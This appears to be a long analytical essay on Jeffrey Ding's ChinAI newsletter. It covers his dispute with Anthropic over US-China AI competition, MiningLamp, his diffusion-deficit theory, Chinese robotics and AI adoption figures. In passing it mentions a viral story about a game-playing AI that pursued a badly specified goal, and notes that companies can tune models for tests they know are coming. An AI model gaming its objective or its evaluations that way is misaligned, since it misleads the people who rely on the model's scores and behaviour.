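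Anthropic shares Ding's earlier fear about safety. It warns that in a "neck-and-neck" contest, companies would rush out models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them. To prevent this, it wants a bigger American lead, which it also expects to make safety talks with China more productive. It objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line, though it also calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute".

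*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (Ding, 2026) disputes seven of the company's assumptions. Ding, who grew up going to church and still attends, compares Anthropic's paper to religious dogma throughout. His most important objection is to the company's timetable. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now the company said 2028. Ding had been hearing since 2017 that such systems were two years away.

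The date matters because the drawbacks of export controls grow with time. For example, the controls encourage China to build its own advanced chips. If AI needs ten years or more to change the balance of power, as Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests, China has time to build them, and the controls look much worse. Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on chips long before the controls and still shows little sign of catching up.

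A forecast that slips by a year or two is poor evidence that the event is a decade away. One reader commented that Ding had not taken seriously the chance of very fast progress, including AI that improves itself. Ding does discuss it briefly, using the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a product with no handwritten code and for a while spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Anthropic's best counterexample is that the makers of Firefox, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This doesn't refute Ding, because finding bugs is easier to speed up than reorganising an army, but it shows that some effects arrive in weeks.

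Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures and imagines entirely American and entirely Chinese AI systems. He made the same argument in 2019. His newer evidence is that Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. He is right that American and Chinese AI are mixed together, but he is a little unfair about the scenarios, which Anthropic calls hypothetical illustrations.

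He answers three of the assumptions in footnotes, with mixed success. He grants "some validity" to the claim that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, since a Chinese regulation may require companies to report software flaws to the government. On distillation, he points out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. That may show hypocrisy, but it doesn't refute the company's claim about Chinese laboratories.

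In the last footnote, Ding doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. He quotes a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding teams to a race can sometimes reduce the danger. But Anthropic's claim is about the distance between competitors, not how many there are. Ding is more convincing when he says that tighter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, though even there he allows that "the juice might be worth the squeeze".

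Near the end of the issue, Ding asks why the paper had provoked so little debate in two weeks. He writes that many of the people best qualified to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. In 2019 he had explained the silence about Bishop in much the same way, though he called the idea half-baked at the time.

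## From Stanford to George Washington University, 2020 to 2026

Ding was a doctoral student at Oxford when he challenged Bill Bishop in 2019. During those years he also had a research post at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington. He then joined Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation as a predoctoral fellow while he finished his Oxford doctorate. He held that position when the McKinsey Global Institute interviewed him in 2021, around the newsletter's third anniversary. By 2022 he was signing off issues as a postdoctoral fellow. The Stanford center lists the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence as his sponsor in *Jeffrey Ding*. By February 2023 he was an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

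ChinAI kept its name and continued its issue numbering each time Ding moved. In 2018 he asked readers to write to him at his Oxford college address, but by 2022 he was using a Gmail account in the newsletter's name. The sign-off called the translations "Jeff Ding's" throughout, and only the sentence about his job changed. George Washington University's faculty profile, *Jeffrey Ding*, lists his research and then mentions that he "also writes" ChinAI. So the newsletter belonged to him rather than to any employer, though the universities probably helped it indirectly, since he could hardly have lived on what his readers paid.

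### How weekly it is

The university's profile describes ChinAI as weekly, while Ding calls it "(sometimes) weekly". Ding's description is more accurate, although he now publishes more regularly than he used to. The table divides the period since April 2019 in two at issue 268, which is dated 3 June 2024 in Ding's podcast feed. It ends with issue 377, the latest with a known date.

| Period | Issues | Weeks | Issues per 100 weeks |
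|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to June 2024 | 220 | 269 | 82 |
| June 2024 to October 2026 | 109 | 123 | 89 |

Ding published 12 issues in the 13 weeks beginning 9 March 2026, according to his archive. He skipped the week of 30 March and published issue 360 a day late, on the Tuesday after Memorial Day.

Ding has kept this up while holding a full-time academic job and writing a book, perhaps partly because a typical issue now needs less translating.

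### What goes into an issue

ChinAI began with chapters of a 500-page book, and Ding still liked long official documents in 2022. For the fourth anniversary, he chose his four favourite issues of the past year. One was a white paper on China's computing power, and he wrote, "An informative white paper will always find a home here." The others were a set of jokes about AI failures, a story about a game-playing AI that went viral in China because its designers had specified its goal badly, and a story about an online group for people who want to depend less on technology.

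By issue 310, Ding was translating fewer long white papers. In issue 343, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he concentrated on the main points of a report on the risks of AI. The report was by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the institutions behind the 500-page book.

He also returned to the same Chinese benchmarks, the tests researchers use to score AI models, in issues 291 and 315. In March 2026 he covered CAICT's new round of safety evaluations and the lessons of its 2025 round. Such repeat coverage is useful because readers can learn little from one set of scores about whether models are improving. Even a series of scores can mislead, since companies can prepare their models for tests they know are coming.

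The biggest change of format is Around the Horn, in which Ding previews ten articles and readers vote on them. He published one about every eight issues between the 21st episode (issue 326) and the 26th (issue 365). For each article he writes a short summary and a note on its publisher. One article in issue 365 was about a report that machines now made more requests than people to the websites hosted by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The article's author asked what this meant for the Chinese web, where much activity happens inside large apps closed to the rest of the internet. Ding identified the publisher, Naojiti, as a technology outlet in Tianjin and reminded readers that he had translated its work on cooling data centres.

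An Around the Horn issue saves Ding from translating a whole article that week and gives readers a look at nine articles he may never translate. One reader wrote under issue 326, "I'm especially interested in 4, 5, or 6."

Ding's interest in what he called "slow news" has outlasted his interest in white papers. The fourth anniversary issue featured an article on the "age-35 predicament" of Chinese technology workers, who joke that a programmer nearing 40 should report for work as a taxi driver. Ding's summary follows Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer whose video about leaving a big internet company had gone viral, and who described his old job as "the manual work of moving bricks". Articles like this describe the people building AI, whom reports on national strategy mostly leave out, rather than who is ahead in the field.

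In the same issue, Ding asked "what is a newsletter for?" and hoped to answer the question better by the fifth year. For the newsletter's eighth anniversary, in April 2026, he listed eight things he had learned about China's AI ecosystem over the year. The list was more like the five takeaways from his first year than the list of favourites from his fourth.

### "China's Palantir" in 2018 and 2026

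Issue 10, from May 2018, was about MiningLamp, a Beijing company that people called "China's Palantir". Palantir is an American firm whose software helps organisations combine and search their data, and nearly all its first customers were military, intelligence or police agencies. MiningLamp was similarly seeking customers among China's public security departments. Ding returned to the subject almost eight years later, in issue 352.

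MiningLamp looked promising at the time of the first issue. EqualOcean's *Tencent-Backed Mininglamp Won a Chinese Top AI Award* reports that the company had revenue of more than 200 million yuan in 2017 and forecast more than 500 million for 2018. Investors, including Tencent, valued it at more than $1 billion. The company said that its software could raise the share of cases police solved by 5 to 20%, and that it made financial firms 3,000 times more efficient at detecting risks. Both claims are the company's own, and it is unclear what the second one means.

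In 2019 the government named MiningLamp a national champion in AI, alongside much bigger companies such as Huawei and Xiaomi. Its founder, Wu Minghui, told the South China Morning Post that police were solving cases with its software "every day" in more than 60 cities and regions (*Chinese data mining firm MiningLamp, now a national AI champion*). The next year MiningLamp raised another $300 million. Feng (2020) reported in *Tencent Leads USD 300 Million Series E for Data Mining Startup MiningLamp* that the company was moving into marketing technology.

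In *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?*, Ding (2026) translated an essay by Jiamin Zhang of the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. By then, Palantir's share price had risen 15-fold since the company went public, and 46% of its revenue came from businesses. Many Chinese firms, including MiningLamp, were trying to copy it. Some specialised in defence, and perhaps only Huawei and Baidu had enough money to copy Palantir properly. Ding concluded that the gap between the Chinese firms and Palantir was "still very very wide".

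Much of the essay is about what Palantir calls forward deployed engineers. The company sends engineers to work at a customer's site, where they learn what the customer needs, and then builds what they learn into a standard product that it can sell to others. Zhang's sources gave several reasons why this is hard to do in China:

- Chinese companies' data systems are less standardised, because fewer of them built their systems for the cloud. Menglin Li, a vice president at MiningLamp, said that on the first day with a client his team has to work out how the client's old systems were put together.
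- Customers won't pay for it. Zhang Chi, who has more than 20 years' experience in the industry, said that no Chinese enterprise would sign a $1 billion contract that was mostly for consulting and on-site work.
- Software companies are further from the army than outsiders assume. Li said that Palantir's employees serve as commissioned officers in the American military, which is "almost unimaginable in China".

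The last reason is the weakest. Ding thought Li might have meant Palantir's chief technology officer, who became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve in 2025, but we can't learn much from one executive about how the two countries' armies buy software. One of Ding's readers asked whether working with the police might be a good enough substitute. Judging by the 60 cities, MiningLamp had plenty of access to the police but still didn't become a company like Palantir.

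In 2018 MiningLamp was notable for its customers. By 2026 it had started with the state and moved on to businesses, the path Chinese firms admire Palantir for taking, but with far less success. MiningLamp has an obvious reason to blame its customers. Still, Zhang Chi's account of what Chinese companies will pay for fits with Li's account of how they keep their data, and both suggest that MiningLamp lacked customers who were ready to use its software.

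### The diffusion argument

Ding read the essay this way because of the academic work he had been doing since Oxford. He mainly argues that a country gains power from a new technology more by spreading it through the whole economy, which he calls diffusion, than by inventing it first. He thinks China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, and calls this gap a "diffusion deficit".

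He developed the theory in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. On his website, Ding says it examines how earlier waves of new technology made some powerful countries stronger and others weaker, and what this could mean for competition over AI between the United States and China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Jeffrey Ding, Ph.D* mentions evidence from historical cases of industrial revolutions and from statistics on how different countries adopted technology.

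The historical part compares two explanations of why some countries pulled ahead. The usual one is that a country wins by dominating the most important new industries. Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use but which take decades to spread. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers that America trained to use them. In the 1980s, Japan did extremely well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and stayed ahead.

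If AI is a technology of this kind, the country with the best model may not gain the most from it, because the gains depend more on how many firms have usable data and staff who know how to apply a model. The old systems Li complained about are a small example of the obstacles Ding means.

One obvious doubt about the theory is that it generalises from only a handful of industrial revolutions, each of which historians can explain in other ways. Another is that AI can do some of the work of installing AI, whereas electricity couldn't rewire a factory. Coding agents, for example, are now quite good at figuring out how a client's old software works. Ding wrote in issue 352 that AI "doesn't just magically solve diffusion challenges", which is surely true, but using AI to install AI might make diffusion take less time than the decades it took in his historical cases.

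### The robots in issue 372

Ding made the argument most combatively in August 2026, in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026). He writes that whenever he gives a talk on the diffusion deficit, a man in the audience asks about China's advantage in "embodied AI", meaning robots. Ding dedicates the issue to this man, who has been to China "once or twice" and prefers books that rely on anecdotes.

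The issue features an investigation by three reporters at the Chinese business outlet *LatePost*. They described how engineers at a robotics firm worth more than 20 billion yuan showed bankers a robot that spent 15 minutes folding a towel and didn't finish. At a factory, the reporters watched another robot take 70 seconds to pick up a bearing and put it in a nearby bin. They thought it would be too slow for factory use even if it were ten times faster. Seven Chinese robotics companies were worth more than 20 billion yuan, and many of them were only a few years old.

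The reporters also looked at who was buying the robots. A state-owned company will often invest in a robotics firm, set up a joint venture with it to collect training data, and then buy its robots for the venture. Four of the top five customers listed in one firm's prospectus were state bodies. Unitree, which had listed in Shanghai the week before, got more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from research uses. Less than 10% came from industry, and half of that was for corporate tours, leaving under 5% for real industrial work.

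Some of the research demand was doubtful too. An executive joked that any company can sell 500 robots, because 500 competitors will each buy one for research. Data-collection centres also buy robots, record them doing tasks and try to sell the recordings back to robotics companies. Visitors saw robots standing idle and data that nobody had bought. One centre had spent 80 million yuan on robots and later resold some of them to schools.

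This is a good answer to the man in the audience, since it shows that sales and valuations are poor measures of how much Chinese industry uses robots. It is weaker evidence for a diffusion deficit, which is supposed to mean being slow to adopt technology that works. A factory that turns down a robot needing 70 seconds to move a bearing is making a sensible decision. If the robots improve and factories still don't buy them, Ding will have a better case.

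### Evidence that China is catching up or adopting quickly

Chinese models were not far behind the best American ones in 2026. Even Anthropic, while arguing for tighter export controls, wrote in May that Chinese laboratories had stayed within months of American ones. Chinese AI was also attracting a lot of investment. In October, Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the Chinese company DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion.

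Neither fact counts against Ding's argument, which allows for China being good at making models. He might even say that such a gap matters less than people think. But the small gap makes diffusion more important, because if both countries have similar models, the outcome will depend more on how well they use them.

Figures on use are more relevant. According to Fortune (2026), Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. That is about 7% of the population, and it shows that Chinese consumers readily adopt AI when it comes as an app. But Ding is mostly concerned with productivity, and chatbot use during a holiday is weak evidence of how factories or hospitals work.

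The figures most at odds with Ding's view are about industry. China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over* reports that 9.6% of Chinese industrial enterprises used AI in 2024 and 47.5% in 2025. The numbers come from the research firm IDC, by way of China's state planning agency. If they mean what they seem to mean, AI spread extremely fast in exactly the part of the Chinese economy where Ding expects it to spread slowly.

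Part of the fivefold rise may come from a change in what counts as using AI, since it is unusual for half of a country's industry to take up anything in a year. A firm might count if one department has a chatbot, even if its data is still in the sort of mess Li described. The planning agency also has an interest in reporting good news. Ding's claim compares China with the United States, so testing it would require American figures based on the same definition, preferably with some measure of how much work the AI does. Even so, this is survey evidence about the right question, while issues 352 and 372 rely mostly on interviews and demonstrations. Another year or two of comparable figures could seriously weaken the case for a diffusion deficit.

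### What a human translator still adds

When Ding started, English speakers needed someone to translate Chinese articles about AI, but a machine can now do it in seconds. Tony Peng's newsletter *Recode China AI* uses an AI agent to compile and draft most of its weekly digest, which Peng then fact-checks and edits. In one quiet holiday week, the newsfeed behind the digest tracked 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese, which is more than Ding could cover.

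A correct translation can still leave out what a reader needs to know. The usual Chinese term for a big technology company, 大厂, also means "big factory". In the issue on 35-year-olds, Ding passed on a scholar's explanation that the term caught on because the work had become standardised and repetitive, like an assembly line. Issue 343 has "Safety/Security" in its title because the Chinese word 安全 means both. A translator who picks one makes a policy sound like it is about either AI accidents or national security. A good AI model can explain these double meanings when asked, but a reader who sees only smooth English has no reason to ask about them.

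Ding also knows which outlets are worth reading and remembers what he has translated before. He could compare the 2026 essay on Palantir with his own issue from 2018, and he trusted *LatePost*'s reporting on robots partly because he had translated its long report on China's technology giants competing to build an AI "super-app".

The drawback is that readers get one man's selection. Ding has a theory about China, and issues 352 and 372 both support it. He also chooses other kinds of articles. Of the 12 issues from the spring of 2026, two were about DeepSeek and one was about China's efforts to build its own computing capacity. But someone who read only ChinAI would probably be more doubtful about Chinese adoption than the industrial figures justify. Ding links to the original articles as well as to his translations, so readers who don't know Chinese can now use cheap machine translation to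 check his version against the source. They can also use it to look up articles he didn't pick.
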